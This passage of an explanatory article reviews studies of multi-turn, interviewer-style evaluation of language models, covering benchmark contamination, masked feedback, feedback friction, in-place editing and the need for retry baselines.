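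The transcript does not show where Llama got these numbers. The interviewer may have restored them in a hint, or Llama may have remembered the original problem. If interviewers often restored the numbers, both the low first scores and some of the later gains come from removing part of the question and then giving it back, as with the one-sentence problem summaries of Pan and colleagues. This probably isn't the main source of the gains, though. The researchers did not rewrite the MINT problems, and there the six models still gained 19.6 points on average, compared with 22.8 on MATH. (Neither experiment has a retry baseline.)

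Stricter marking also lowered the first scores. Kim and colleagues had the interviewer check the working as well as the final answer, and GPT-3.5 reached the right answer through faulty working on 3% of the MATH questions.

### What a follow-up question can reveal

The same transcript contains a useful follow-up. The interviewer asked how to find $a$, $b$ and $c$ from $ab = 52$, $ac = 234$ and $bc = 72$. Llama divided 234 by 52 and got 9/4 instead of 9/2. From this it got $b^2 = 32$ and concluded that $b = 4$. Its final values, 13, 4 and 18, were all correct, so a test that marked only those values would have given it full credit. The follow-up showed that its derivation didn't work, and that it had probably forced the algebra to fit an answer it already had.

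The interviewer missed both errors and criticized Llama for multiplying $b$ by 2, which Llama hadn't done. Llama agreed with the criticism and repeated the faulty derivation.

A conversation with a fixed script can't adapt in this way. In MT-Bench, for example, the second question of each conversation is written in advance. One conversation starts by asking for four headlines, then asks for changes to the second one. DeepSeek-Math answered the first question with unrelated computer code, so the next question made no sense. Only 27 of the 80 second questions in MT-Bench depend on the first answer, whereas 54 of the interviewer's follow-ups to GPT-4o did. Qwen2.5-Math scored 2.7 out of 10 on the scripted second questions and 4.9 on the interviewer's. Some of that improvement may be due to the interviewer giving a weak model easier questions, since it changed the subject more often with Qwen2.5-Math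 than with GPT-4o.

Follow-up scores also need careful interpretation. On MATH, GPT-4o answered 99% of follow-ups correctly after solving the original problem, but only 17% after failing it. GPT-3.5 scored 90% and 56%. GPT-3.5's higher score after failures isn't evidence that it handles them better, because GPT-4o failed fewer problems, and those were presumably harder. The interviewer also asks different questions in the two cases, about the interviewee's reasoning after a solved problem and about what it misunderstood after a failed one. Kim and colleagues accept that follow-ups are for learning about a model's behavior, not for comparing accuracy across models. GPT-4o's overall score of 93% is especially uninformative, because it is possible only if more than nine in ten follow-ups came after solved problems, yet GPT-4o still failed 36% of the problems after three attempts.

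The Interview Report combines scores, error types and a written summary. The summary for GPT-4o on MATH lists its step-by-step explanations as a strength and its handling of geometry as a weakness. The summary is easy to read, but the researchers checked the rewriting, feedback and follow-ups against human judgment, not the reports' conclusions. The sample reports give first-attempt scores of 72% for GPT-4o and 58% for Llama 3.1 8B, far above the 44.4% and 12.8% in the main results, presumably because the questions or setup differed.

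### Can a memorized answer survive questioning?

Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data, so the model can score well by recalling them. Suppose a model has learned from a leaked test that the answer to a question about why ice floats is B. Knowing the letter does not help it when an interviewer asks what would happen to a lake in winter if ice were denser than water, whereas a model that understands density can answer both questions.

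*KIEval* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) bases an evaluation on this argument. The interviewee first answers a multiple-choice question from an existing benchmark. The interviewer, called the interactor, then asks about the subject for up to five rounds. It is given the question, the interviewee's answer and, judging by the notation of the published algorithm, the answer key. The researchers told it to stay neutral, challenge assumptions and not teach, so unlike the other interviewers, it should not give hints. They also told it that the interviewee was probably wrong.

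A separate evaluator reads the conversation and rates every reply from 1 (poor) to 4 (strong) on accuracy, logic, relevance, coherence and conciseness, and then overall. It can end the conversation early if the interviewee goes off topic, repeats itself or says nothing. Both roles used GPT-4, but with different instructions. If $s_i$ is the score in round $i$ of $n$, the final score is

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i w_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}, \qquad w_i = e^{-i/n}$$

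The weights favor early rounds. In a five-round conversation, the first round counts for 29% of the total and the last for 13%.

To test the argument, the researchers contaminated a model on purpose. They took Meta's LLaMA 2 7B, trained one copy on ordinary conversations, and made two more copies that also saw the test set of ARC-Challenge, a collection of science questions. One saw it as pre-training text and the other as examples in fine-tuning, the later stage that teaches a model to respond to instructions. They compared all three with Meta's own chat version:

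| Version of LLaMA 2 7B | Test accuracy (%) | Interview, overall | Interview, accuracy | Interview, relevance | Interview, conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 52.8 | 66.3 | 61.7 | 84.4 | 70.6 |
| Leak in fine-tuning | 69.8 | 56.1 | 52.8 | 72.8 | 57.7 |
| Leak in pre-training | 76.8 | 51.2 | 50.8 | 65.6 | 49.0 |
| Meta's chat version | 57.8 | 77.9 | 75.3 | 90.1 | 74.0 |

The leaks raised test accuracy by 17 and 24 points but didn't raise the interview score, which is good evidence that memorizing test items doesn't raise a model's score in this kind of interview. The interview also compares well with a common way of detecting leaks, which looks for text to which a model assigns suspiciously high probability. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, that method scored 0.89 for the leak in pre-training but only 0.54 for the leak in fine-tuning. It also requires the model's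 internal probabilities, while an interview requires only the model's replies.

However, the contaminated copies did worse than the clean one in the interview, and lack of understanding alone wouldn't explain this. The extra training seems to have made them worse at conversation. They lost more on relevance and conciseness than on accuracy, and the evaluator often stopped their conversations because they drifted off topic or repeated themselves. Better training in conversation can also produce a large gap between interview and test scores. Meta's chat version scored 11.6 points above the clean copy in the interview but only 5 points above it on the test.

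This matters for Yu and colleagues' suspicion of contamination in Yi-6B, a model from the company 01.AI. On C-Eval, a Chinese exam, Yi-6B answered 71.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 50.8% for GPT-3.5. In the interviews, however, Yi-6B scored 55.6 and GPT-3.5 scored 83.3. Contamination would produce this pattern, but a model that knows a lot of Chinese course material and is poor at discussing it would also produce it.

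The argument could also fail for a model trained on other material. The leaked material here was mostly short answers. A model that has also seen published explanations of the answers might recite a convincing reason when the interviewer asks for one, and the most natural follow-ups are the easiest to prepare for in this way. A follow-up can also supply part of the solution, as the three equations did for Llama. Even a model that answers every follow-up well because it understands the material may have seen the test, and its test score may then be too high.

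Kim and colleagues tested rewriting without follow-ups as a defense. They fine-tuned two small models, OLMoE and Zephyr, on various data mixtures, some of which included the MATH test set. The contaminated versions of OLMoE scored between 56% and 84% on the original questions and between 8% and 15% on the rewritten ones. The clean versions scored 5% or 6% on the rewritten questions, so rewriting removed nearly all of the false gain.

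### Choosing the next question by difficulty

An interviewer that discusses one question at length learns little about the rest of a subject. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeAgent*, try to cover more of it and to match the difficulty of each question to the interviewee. Their interviewer, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, starts with three benchmark questions and then asks up to three new ones. A correct answer earns 1 point if the question is easy, 1.5 if it is medium and 2 if it is hard. (Questions without a label count as medium.) The average over all questions so far determines the next level:

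$$\text{next level} = \begin{cases} \text{easy} & \text{if the average is at most } 0.5 \\ \text{medium} & \text{if it is above } 0.5 \text{ and at most } 1 \\ \text{hard} & \text{if it is above } 1 \end{cases}$$

An interviewee that gets two of three unlabeled questions right has 3 points, an average of 1 per question, so the next question is medium. If it answers that correctly, its average rises to 1.125 and the next question is hard. If not, the average falls to 0.75 and the level stays at medium.

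The software chooses topics using a network of the people, diseases, events and other entities in the benchmark's reference texts, where two entities are linked if they occur in the same text. It starts from an entity in the original questions, follows the links from one entity to the next and collects passages, from which GPT-4.1 writes a question at the chosen difficulty level. In the published algorithm, the interviewee's replies affect only the difficulty of the next question, as in an adaptive exam.

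At the end of the interview, GPT-4.1 writes suggestions about the interviewee's apparent gaps. To validate this diagnosis, Shi and colleagues asked the original questions again with the suggestions attached. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, scores rose from 80.1% to 92.8% for GLM4-Flash, from 85.0% to 92.4% for GPT-4.1, from 91.7% to 96.4% for Qwen3 and from 91.0% to 94.6% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were versions from April to June 2025. On QuALITY, a reading test in which the models were given the text, scores rose by only 1 to 4 points.

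As in MINT, the gains could come from good diagnosis or from leaks. In the case the researchers describe in detail, GLM4-Flash failed a question about abdominal injuries, then failed every new question that involved injuries to the duodenum, part of the small intestine. After GPT-4.1 gave it specific advice on these injuries, it got the original question right. The diagnosis is convincing, but the advice also covered the concept that the original question depended on.

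In one check, the researchers gave models only suggestions written for other questions that mention some of the same entities. GLM4-Flash still gained 7.1 points, compared with 9.1 from suggestions written for the question itself, and GPT-4.1 gained 5.6, compared with 6.9. Most of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on hints about one particular answer, although this test has no retry baseline either.

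The other check was to remove parts of the procedure. Without the new questions, the MedQA gain fell from 12.7 to 6.4 points for GLM4-Flash, from 7.5 to 4.9 for GPT-4.1 and from 4.7 to 1.3 for Qwen3, so the interview itself improved the suggestions. Adapting the difficulty mattered less. Without it, the gain fell by about 3 points for GLM4-Flash and by about half a point for each of the other two.

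Their contamination test mostly agrees with the earlier ones. Fine-tuning three small models on the benchmark questions raised accuracy on those questions by 5 to 20 points for MedQA and by 33 to 43 points for MultiHop-RAG, a set of questions about news articles. On the new questions, the contaminated models usually did about as well as the clean ones or somewhat worse. The exception was the contaminated Qwen2.5-7B, which still scored 3 to 6 points higher than its clean version on MultiHop-RAG.

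### Comparing models that took different tests

Rewriting a question can make it harder. In the study by Kim and colleagues, four co-authors reviewed 105 of GPT-4o's rewrites and accepted 89.5%, using criteria that ruled out changes in complexity. But in the study's contamination test, the clean versions of Zephyr scored 6% to 10% on the original MATH questions and only 1% to 4% on the rewritten ones. These versions had not trained on the test set, so losing memorized answers can't explain the drop. New questions can be easier or harder than the originals. In tests by Shi and colleagues, the clean Llama 3 8B scored 62% on the original MedQA questions and 68% to 70% on the new ones, but its score on MultiHop-RAG fell from 49% to about 28%.

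When questions depend on earlier answers, each interviewee also takes a different test. Kim and colleagues limit this problem by giving every model the same rewritten questions, so only the feedback and follow-ups differ. Yu and colleagues fix the random seed and turn off random sampling, which makes an interview repeatable for one model but doesn't give two models the same questions.

Shi and colleagues award more points for harder questions, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose one model answers all three opening questions correctly, then fails two hard questions and a medium one, for a final average of 0.75. Another answers only one opening question correctly, then gets an easy question and two medium ones right. It finishes with 0.92, although it did much worse on the only questions that both models received. Adaptive exams for people usually avoid this by measuring each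 question's difficulty on earlier candidates, which isn't possible for a question that GPT-4.1 has just written.

The interviewer's own mistakes also affect the score. The reviewers judged 85.8% of GPT-4o's feedback messages acceptable, compared with 58.1% when Llama 3.1 8B was the interviewer. Acceptable feedback had to fit the answer and agree with the reference solution without revealing it. GPT-4o sometimes criticized correct work, repeated itself or treated the reference solution as the only valid method. Its errors tended to occur in a minority of interviews, where the feedback was bad from the start. If the errors had been independent, the share of interviews with acceptable feedback throughout would have fallen by about 18% by the third turn, but it fell by only 4%.

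Yu and colleagues guard against such mistakes by using only questions that their interviewer and evaluator models can answer. This makes the marking more reliable, but it removes the questions that would be most useful for testing a model stronger than the interviewer. Three people also rated 100 conversations, and the evaluator's scores correlated highly with theirs, at 0.81. However, all three raters were authors of the paper, and they judged the replies, not the quality of the interviewer's questions.

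Kim and colleagues say that their interviews give more consistent scores than marking a single answer, and favour long answers less. When they repeated the interviews five times, the standard deviation on DepthQA fell from 2.4 points at the first attempt to 0.8 at the fifth, but on MATH it rose from 3.6 to 7.0. The spread on MATH is large enough to make the order of the three weakest models after feedback uncertain. On DepthQA, answer length had a correlation of 0.37 with the score when a model marked a single answer, and the correlation weakened as the interview went on. This may partly be because almost every answer scored close to perfect by then, which left little variation for length to explain.

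An interviewer may also give higher scores to models of its own kind. When GPT-4o and the two Llama models interviewed one another, only Llama 3.1 70B gave itself higher scores on MATH than the other interviewers gave it, and the difference was too small to change the ranking. On follow-ups, it also scored the other models generously, so the researchers couldn't tell whether it favored itself or asked easier questions.

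Yu and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus mark conversations that GPT-4 had already marked. Both ranked three models in the same order, but GPT-4 put GPT-3.5, also from OpenAI, 11.4 points ahead of LLaMA 2 70B, while Claude put it only 2.3 points ahead. The difference could be because GPT-4 favored another OpenAI model, or because Claude was lenient in general, since it gave both models more than 96 out of 100. GPT-4 was the interviewer in all of these conversations, so the researchers couldn't check whether it had asked GPT-3.5 easier questions.

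## Feedback written from the answer, with the answer masked

Only instructions kept most of the interviewers described so far from revealing the answer. In *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added a program that deletes the final answer from each message before the interviewee reads it. They wanted to know how close to perfect a model gets when an interviewer that has the answer keeps telling it what went wrong. The models improved a lot but still fell short of perfect, and the paper calls this resistance feedback friction. They released the paper in June 2025 and published a revised version at NeurIPS that year.

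### Nine tasks, ten attempts

AIME 2024 has 30 problems from an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, and GPQA has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The other tasks are MATH-500, the multiple-choice exams MMLU and MMLU Pro, the trivia sets TriviaQA and PopQA, and two sets of five-digit multiplications. In one of the multiplication sets, the interviewee must treat the numbers as base 16, where 7 × 7 is 31.

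The models interviewed were Meta's Llama 3.3, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude was tested with and without extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. Each model had up to ten attempts at a question and could see all its earlier attempts and the replies to them.

The researchers compared three kinds of reply to a wrong answer. The first only tells the interviewee that it was wrong and asks it to try again. In the second, the interviewee writes its own feedback. It sees the correct answer next to its failed attempt, explains what went wrong, and then tries again with only the explanation to help it. In the third, which provides the strongest feedback, GPT-4.1 mini writes the explanation instead. The model that writes the feedback always sees the final answer, and it also sees a worked solution for AIME, MATH-500,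 GPQA and the multiplications.

The masking program searches each message for a fixed set of forms of the answer and replaces any it finds with the word "masked". On trivia questions it hides every listed variant of the name, and on multiple-choice questions it hides the letter. It does not hide descriptions of the correct option's content. Only the interviewer's instructions forbid these, so a paraphrase can get through. The program also leaves in the steps that lead up to the answer.

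In ordinary multiplication, the program also hides the partial products, because otherwise only an addition would remain. In base 16 it leaves them visible. No model got more than 20% of those problems right even after ten attempts, so a message that gives away most of the work doesn't guarantee success. (Jiang and colleagues add that imperfect knowledge of base 16 also made the feedback worse.)

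One published sample of the worked solutions gives 19,365 × 12,534 as 242,579,910, but the correct product is 242,720,910. This is presumably a slip in the figure, since both Claude models ended close to 100% on ordinary multiplication.

### The ceiling, and who gets the blame

Jiang and colleagues compare each final score with a "target accuracy", which is the score of an ideal interviewee that makes full use of all the feedback. It can be lower than 100%, because some feedback is wrong or unclear and some questions are faulty. The section that they cite for the calculation contains an analysis of errors but no formula. The natural reading is that an ideal interviewee would also have solved every question on which the real one failed through its own fault. If $A$ is the final accuracy and $r$ is the share of unsolved questions in which the interviewee was at fault, then

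$$\text{target accuracy} = A + (1 - A)\,r$$

The published numbers fit this reading. For Claude 3.7 with extended thinking on GPQA, the researchers attribute 85.7% of the failures to the interviewee and 14.3% to the feedback, which correspond to six and one out of seven. If Claude left seven of the 198 questions unsolved, its final accuracy was 96.5% and its target was 99.5%. This 3-point gap matches the low end of the range the researchers report for GPQA.

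On this reading, the gap is the share of all questions on which the interviewee failed and was judged to be at fault, so it depends on how the researchers assigned blame. They had o4-mini read the full transcript of each problem that the two Claude models never solved and sort the failures into "feedback resistance" (the interviewee did not properly use good feedback), poor feedback, and other causes such as an ambiguous question or an answer in the wrong format.

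Resistance to feedback accounted for all of the failures on AIME, 86% to 100% on GPQA, about 72% on TriviaQA and about 64% on MMLU Pro. Poor feedback accounted for nearly all the rest. The difference between tasks makes sense because GPT-4.1 mini had a worked solution for AIME and GPQA, but for the other two it had only the final answer and had to find the error itself. On those two, o4-mini attributed a quarter or more of the failures to GPT-4.1 mini's feedback.

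To check these labels, two people independently classified 50 randomly chosen errors from each task. They agreed with o4-mini 96% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-4.1 mini in the same role. (Given their first-attempt scores, the two Claude models can't have left 50 AIME problems unsolved between them, so some of the sample must have come from elsewhere. The researchers don't explain this.)

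High agreement shows that people apply the label in the same way, but the label covers both interviewees that ignore a hint and those that accept it but can't use it. For example, a geometry problem in the paper asks for the probability that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the centre than to any corner. Llama 4 Scout answered 1/4 because it assumed that the region near the centre is a smaller rectangle. The feedback correctly explained that the boundaries are slanted lines, halfway between the centre and each corner. Scout agreed that this had changed its understanding of the problem, then described a square and answered 1/4 again.

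The answer is 1/2. If the rectangle is cut into quarters, each quarter has the rectangle's centre at one corner and a vertex of the rectangle at the opposite corner, so by symmetry half of each quarter is closer to the centre than to that vertex. The feedback did not contain this idea. Scout certainly failed to use what it had learned, but a student who wrote the same thing might not have known how to continue.

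Scout's response was typical. When asked, models said they understood the feedback in more than 95% of replies and claimed to be willing to update in more than 96%. Such replies are evidently unreliable, so an interviewer shouldn't use them to decide whether a hint has worked.

### What ten attempts are worth on a four-option test

The best models ended 15% to 25% below the ceiling on AIME and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the AIME gap is five to eight problems. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four attempts.

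The table compares these results with first-attempt scores, where available from the paper, and with two kinds of blind guessing. All figures are percentages of questions solved.

| | First attempt | Ten attempts, verdict only | Ten attempts, feedback from GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick on AIME | 20 to 35 | 46.7 | 73.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick on GPQA | chart only | 85.9 | 96.5 |
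| Llama 3.3 on GPQA | 54.5 | 84.3 | 90.9 |
| Guessing on GPQA, random letter each time | 25.0 | 94.4 | n/a |
| Guessing on GPQA, no letter twice | 25.0 | 100 | n/a |

(The verdict-only scores come from subtracting the reported differences. The first and last scores for Llama 3.3 come from adding up results that the researchers published for groups of questions, and assume that GPT-4.1 mini wrote the feedback for those.)

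GPQA questions have four options, so a guesser that never repeats a rejected option solves every question by the fourth attempt. Even a guesser that picks at random each time solves $1 - 0.75^{10}$ of them, or 94.4%, within ten attempts, which is more than Llama 3.3 solved with help from an interviewer that had the worked solutions. MMLU Pro questions have ten options and the interviewee has ten attempts, so a guesser that never repeats a rejected option solves all of those too.

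An assisted score of 96.5% on GPQA is therefore no evidence that a model knows 96.5% of the material, with or without good hints. With verdicts alone, the study's closest equivalent to a retry baseline, Llama 3.3 achieved about four fifths of its improvement over the first attempt. On AIME, however, blind guessing is nearly useless because answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The 26.7 points that Maverick gained from feedback over verdicts alone must therefore come from something in the messages, whether a good diagnosis or a step of the solution.

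Another analysis in the paper supports the same point more directly. The researchers had Llama 3.3 answer each GPQA question 100 times without help. On 58 questions it was right less than 10% of the time, which is worse than guessing. It eventually solved 47 of these in the interview, though it is hard to argue that it already knew the answers.

Elimination can't be the only reason, though. TriviaQA has no options, yet in the interview Llama 3.3 solved about three quarters of the 122 questions there that it almost never got right by itself. Since the software hid the names, the hints most likely narrowed down the answer in other ways. In a test of whether a model remembers facts, such hints leave it much less to remember by itself.

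Jiang and colleagues anticipate the objection about elimination for MMLU and MMLU Pro. They reply that models tend to keep choosing the same one or two options through repeated corrections, even when those options are demonstrably wrong, rather than working through all the options in turn.

This must be true of the questions that stayed unsolved. An interviewee that gives ten wrong answers to a four-option question has only three wrong options to choose from, so at least seven of its answers are repeats. But the assisted score counts the questions the interviewee solved, and the reply has no figures for those. A correct answer on the third attempt may come from understanding the hint, or from having only two options left. The reply does show that models are bad at eliminating options, but it doesn't show that their correct answers came from something other than elimination.

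The scores also can't show whether feedback does harm, because the interview on a question ends as soon as the interviewee gets it right. They therefore can't distinguish a model that abandons correct answers under pressure from one that defends them. Some models did get worse in MINT and in the DevAI interviews, where the setup allowed it.

### Forcing new answers, and looking for a cause

One remedy for a model that keeps repeating rejected answers is to make it vary them. The researchers tried this with Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, first by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The temperature was 0 on the first attempt and rose by 0.15 on each later one. The answers became more varied but rarely more correct.

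They then combined this with a filter. On each attempt, the interviewee produced 25 answers. The software removed any that the checker had already rejected and picked one of the rest at random. If none were left, it picked one of the original 25. This helped on both multiple-choice and open questions, but scores still fell short of the target.

On GPQA's four-option questions, the filter removes options that the checker has already rejected. If the 25 answers had included at least one untried option each time, the interviewee would have solved every question by its fourth attempt. It didn't, so on some questions all 25 answers must have been options already rejected. This is better evidence of clinging to wrong answers than the researchers' general description of it. It also makes the temperature setting an unlikely cause.

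The search for a cause was less conclusive than the abstract suggests. The abstract lists overconfidence among the causes that the researchers ruled out, but one of their own analyses links confidence to resistance. They sampled 50 answers from a model after feedback, grouped those with the same final answer, and calculated the semantic entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the estimated probability of group $i$. If all 50 answers agree, $H$ is 0, and an even split between two answers gives about 0.69. Where the answers agreed, the normalized gain from feedback was close to zero. Where they were spread out, it reached 0.4 to 0.8.

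Models with higher confidence improved less. This is partly a result of how confidence was measured, because a model that gives the same wrong answer 50 times after reading the feedback counts as confident and has also already failed to use the feedback. A different measure of confidence, based on the probability that the model assigned to its first answer, predicted improvement poorly. These results seem neither to establish nor to rule out overconfidence as a reason that models fail to improve.

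The evidence against other explanations varies in quality. Models were no more resistant to feedback about famous people and places than about obscure ones, with fame measured by Wikipedia page views. Harder problems did not produce more resistance either, at least in multiplication, where Scout improved more on six-digit than on five-digit numbers.

The researchers also argue that persistent failures are specific to each model, because different models fail on different questions. On GPQA, the three Llama models made 37 errors on 29 different questions, and all three failed on only two of those questions. Two is still far more than chance would produce, since about 0.05 shared failures would be expected if the 37 errors fell independently on the 198 questions. Some GPQA questions therefore seem hard to correct for all three models. On five-digit multiplication, all three failed on one question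 out of 141, which is about what chance would produce.

### Editing the answer instead of sending a message

In all of these interviews, the faulty answer stays in the conversation and the feedback follows it. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *In-Place Feedback*, suspected that the old mistakes hinder correction, and proposed editing the answer directly. Suppose an interviewee writes that seven eights are 54, so the total with a delivery charge of 10 is 64. The editor changes 54 to 56, deletes everything after it that depended on the error, and lets the interviewee continue from there as though it had written 56 itself.

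To test this at scale, the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini in place of a human expert. Its prompt included the correct answer, and it pointed out the earliest serious error in the interviewee's response and suggested a fix. A program masked the final answer in this feedback, as in the study by Jiang and colleagues. In the ordinary condition, the interviewee received the feedback as a message. For in-place feedback, GPT-5-mini also edited the interviewee's response.

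Choi and colleagues used a version of GPQA without answer options, which removes the problem of elimination. It keeps the 126 questions that have a clear answer when nobody can see the choices. These are the percentages solved by the tenth answer:

| Interviewee | First answer | Error named, no fix: message | Error named, no fix: edit | With a fix: message | With a fix: edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
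| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.3 | 15.9 | 23.0 | 46.0 | 69.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.6 | 11.1 | 15.1 | 27.0 | 53.2 |

Editing beat messages in every comparison, and on the other four benchmarks as well. But adding a suggested fix made a bigger difference than editing. Messages raised Qwen's score by less than 6 points when they only named the error and by almost 36 when they included a fix. Bare verdicts had raised Llama 3.3's score by about 30 points when it had answer options. Llama 3.3 is a much larger model, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the suspicion that the options accounted for much of that gain.

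With in-place feedback, a model that has the answer writes the correction directly into the interviewee's text. Choi and colleagues had another model review the edits, and it found that only 1.6% of those on the mathematics problems rewrote valid content beyond the scope of the feedback. The editor therefore did not take over the whole answer, but the interviewee still might not have found the corrected step without it. Editing is a sensible way for an expert to work with a model, but it is even less suitable than a hint for finding out what the model can do by itself.

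To separate the effect of the edit from that of removing the old mistakes, the researchers also sent the edited answer back as an ordinary message and left the earlier conversation in place. On GPQA, this raised Qwen to 61.1% and Gemma to 51.6%, so most of the advantage came from locating and repairing the error. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the message made little difference, and the interviewees improved substantially only when they continued from a clean text.

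Choi and colleagues could also measure harm, which the protocol of Jiang and colleagues rules out. They used logic puzzles in which the interviewee fills a grid, and a solver program supplied the correct values of up to four wrong cells per turn. With ordinary messages, the interviewees kept more than 90% of their correct cells from one answer to the next. As the conversation grew longer, however, they corrected fewer of the cells included in the feedback. They also corrected fewer of the other wrong cells, eventually less than 10% per turn.

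When the researchers cut the history down to the latest answer and the latest message, two of the three small models became better at correcting errors that the feedback had not mentioned, but all three lost more of what they already had right. A long record of past attempts therefore seems to make a model repeat both its errors and what it got right. This is a plausible partial explanation of feedback friction, since Jiang and colleagues showed their interviewees the full history every time.

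People liked editing too. Fifteen participants, each of whom had written at least one paper in English, corrected Gemma 3 27B's summaries of papers they knew well. They rated editing above messages on all five questions, with the largest difference in fatigue, but preferred to mix the two freely. Several complained that messages made the model change parts they had been happy with. Editing was less useful when they could see that something was wrong but didn't know how to fix it. These are opinions about the process, and the study did not independently check whether the final summaries were accurate.

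### Larger and newer models

The advantage of editing may shrink as models improve. On the hard mathematics problems, Gemma 3 27B scored 92.4% after five answers with editing and 91.0% with messages. On GPQA, the difference was still 7 points. Choi and colleagues did not test closed models, partly because most commercial providers don't let users make a model continue from an edited answer.

Neither study includes an interviewee from 2026, so neither shows how strong feedback friction is in current systems. Jiang and colleagues suggest that newer and more powerful models may be more receptive to good feedback. On GPQA, adding GPT-4.1 mini's feedback to verdicts gained 13.1 points for Llama 4 Scout and 10.6 for Llama 4 Maverick, but only 6.6 for the older Llama 3.3. On AIME, however, Llama 3.3 and Maverick gained the same amount.

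## Separating the effect of feedback from the effect of another attempt

A model that gets several attempts at a question is more likely to solve it than a model that gets one, even if nobody tells it anything useful in between. Suppose the model has the same chance $p$ of success on every attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all $k$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^k$, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

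$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.2$, this is 67% after five attempts and 89% after ten. An interviewer that sent four meaningless messages would therefore seem to have raised the score from 20% to 67%. Normalized gain doesn't remove the effect. It would be $(0.67 - 0.20)/0.80 = 0.59$, which looks like a good response to feedback.

It would be convenient to calculate what retries are worth from the first-attempt score and subtract it. This doesn't work, because sets of questions with the same average can respond very differently to retries:

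| Chance of success on each attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% on every question | 20% | 67% | 89% |
| 40% on half the questions, 0 on the rest | 20% | 46% | 50% |
| 100% on a fifth of the questions, 0 on the rest | 20% | 20% | 20% |

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula and checks it on 128 mathematics problems. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with more attempts, as the formula predicts. The average improved much more slowly, because the models had only a tiny chance of success on some problems. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) derives similar curves either from a mix of easy and difficult problems or from correlated attempts. Attempts in an interview are surely correlated, since the interviewee usually sees its last answer and may repeat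 it. Researchers therefore have to measure the effect of retries by running them, rather than calculate it from the formula.

### Stopping at the correct answer

The formula also assumes that a correct answer will be recognized when it appears. In most of the interviews described so far, a checker does this and then ends the questioning. This helps the interviewee because a further question shows that all its earlier answers were wrong, and because it has no chance to change a correct answer.

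Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, measured how much this help is worth. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer a question, review the answer and then answer again, for up to two rounds. In one condition, the researchers used the correct answer to decide when to stop. In the other, the models had to decide for themselves whether to keep an answer. GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA has five options per question. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

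| Model and test | One answer | Review, stopping at the correct answer | Review, no such stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 on GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 on GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 on CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Neither model received a hint. The stopping rule alone turned a loss into a gain in every row, and for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA it made a difference of 48 points.

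Part of the loss may come from the wording of the review prompt. A published example asks the model to find problems with its answer, which is misleading if the answer is right. With more neutral wording, GPT-4 Turbo lost only 1 to 1.5 points after two rounds. But Llama 2 dropped from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K with the same neutral prompt, so wording can't explain the whole loss.

In the first version of their paper, Huang and colleagues also replaced the model's reviews with random guesses among the options it had not yet tried, again stopping at the correct answer. As on GPQA, eliminating wrong options was enough to raise accuracy substantially. Two guesses brought GPT-3.5 to 87.9% on CommonSenseQA and GPT-4 to 91.0%, which is higher than GPT-4 scored with its own reviews.

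Feedback can also help mostly by supplying an instruction that was missing from the first prompt, as it did in a task that Huang and colleagues took from earlier research. A model had to write a text that used 20 to 30 given words, but the original instructions didn't clearly say that it must use all of them. With those instructions, GPT-3.5 covered 53.0% of the words at first and 61.1% after correcting itself. When Huang and colleagues added the requirement to the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% immediately, and self-correction then reduced the figure to 75.1%. The interviewers of Pan and colleagues similarly restored details that the researchers had cut from coding problems.

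### Does it matter what the message says?

Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, varied the content of the feedback while keeping the number of attempts the same. They gave GPT-4 100 puzzles in which it had to color the points of a small network so that no two connected points had the same color. GPT-4 solved 16% with one answer. A program that could check any coloring perfectly then replied to wrong answers, for up to fifteen rounds. Whether the program only asked GPT-4 to try again, named one error or listed them all, the score was about 40%. GPT-4 also scored 40% when it gave fifteen separate answers with no feedback and a puzzle counted as solved if any of them was correct.

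GPT-4 acted on the messages. When the program named a pair of connected points with the same color, GPT-4 gave them different colors 94% of the time. It also changed the colors 94% of the time when the program falsely named a pair that was fine. These changes brought it no closer to a complete solution, presumably because recoloring one pair often creates a conflict somewhere else.

When GPT-4 had to check its own work, it finished with a correct coloring in 1 of 100 puzzles, although it had produced one along the way in 40. This matches the earlier 40%, but here nothing stopped GPT-4 when it reached a correct coloring.

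A result from July 2026 shows that newer models also have this problem, at least small ones. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compares ways of giving code models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters up to eight attempts. Feedback from running the failed program raised their pass rates by 0.0, 2.6 and 0.8 points over a placebo, and none of these differences was statistically significant. For the two smaller models, the placebo did worse than blind resampling, in which the model starts afresh without seeing its failed program, by 6.1 and 6.9 points. The largest model did about equally well either way. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) had already found that repairing a program does not always beat writing new ones with the same budget, especially when the budget is small.

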